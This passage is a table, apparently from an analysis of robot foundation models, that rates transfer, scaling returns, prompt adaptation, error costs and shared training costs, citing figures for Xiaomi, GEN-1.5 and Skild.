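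| Transfer between tasks and bodies | Partly present | Knowledge of objects and tasks carries over fairly well; grip, pressure and recovery mostly don't |
| Steady returns to scale | Present | Xiaomi's success rate rose from 26% to 75% with more recordings, though each doubling of data now helps less |
| Adaptation by prompt | Partly present | GEN-1.5 succeeds 59% of the time after one demonstration; paying customers still fine-tune |
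| Cheap checking and tolerable errors | Absent in most jobs | Simulators check attempts cheaply, but real failures need staff and can cause damage; parcel sorting is more forgiving |
| A training cost shared by many users | Partly present | Skild's software runs on hundreds of robots; general language models share their costs with office users |
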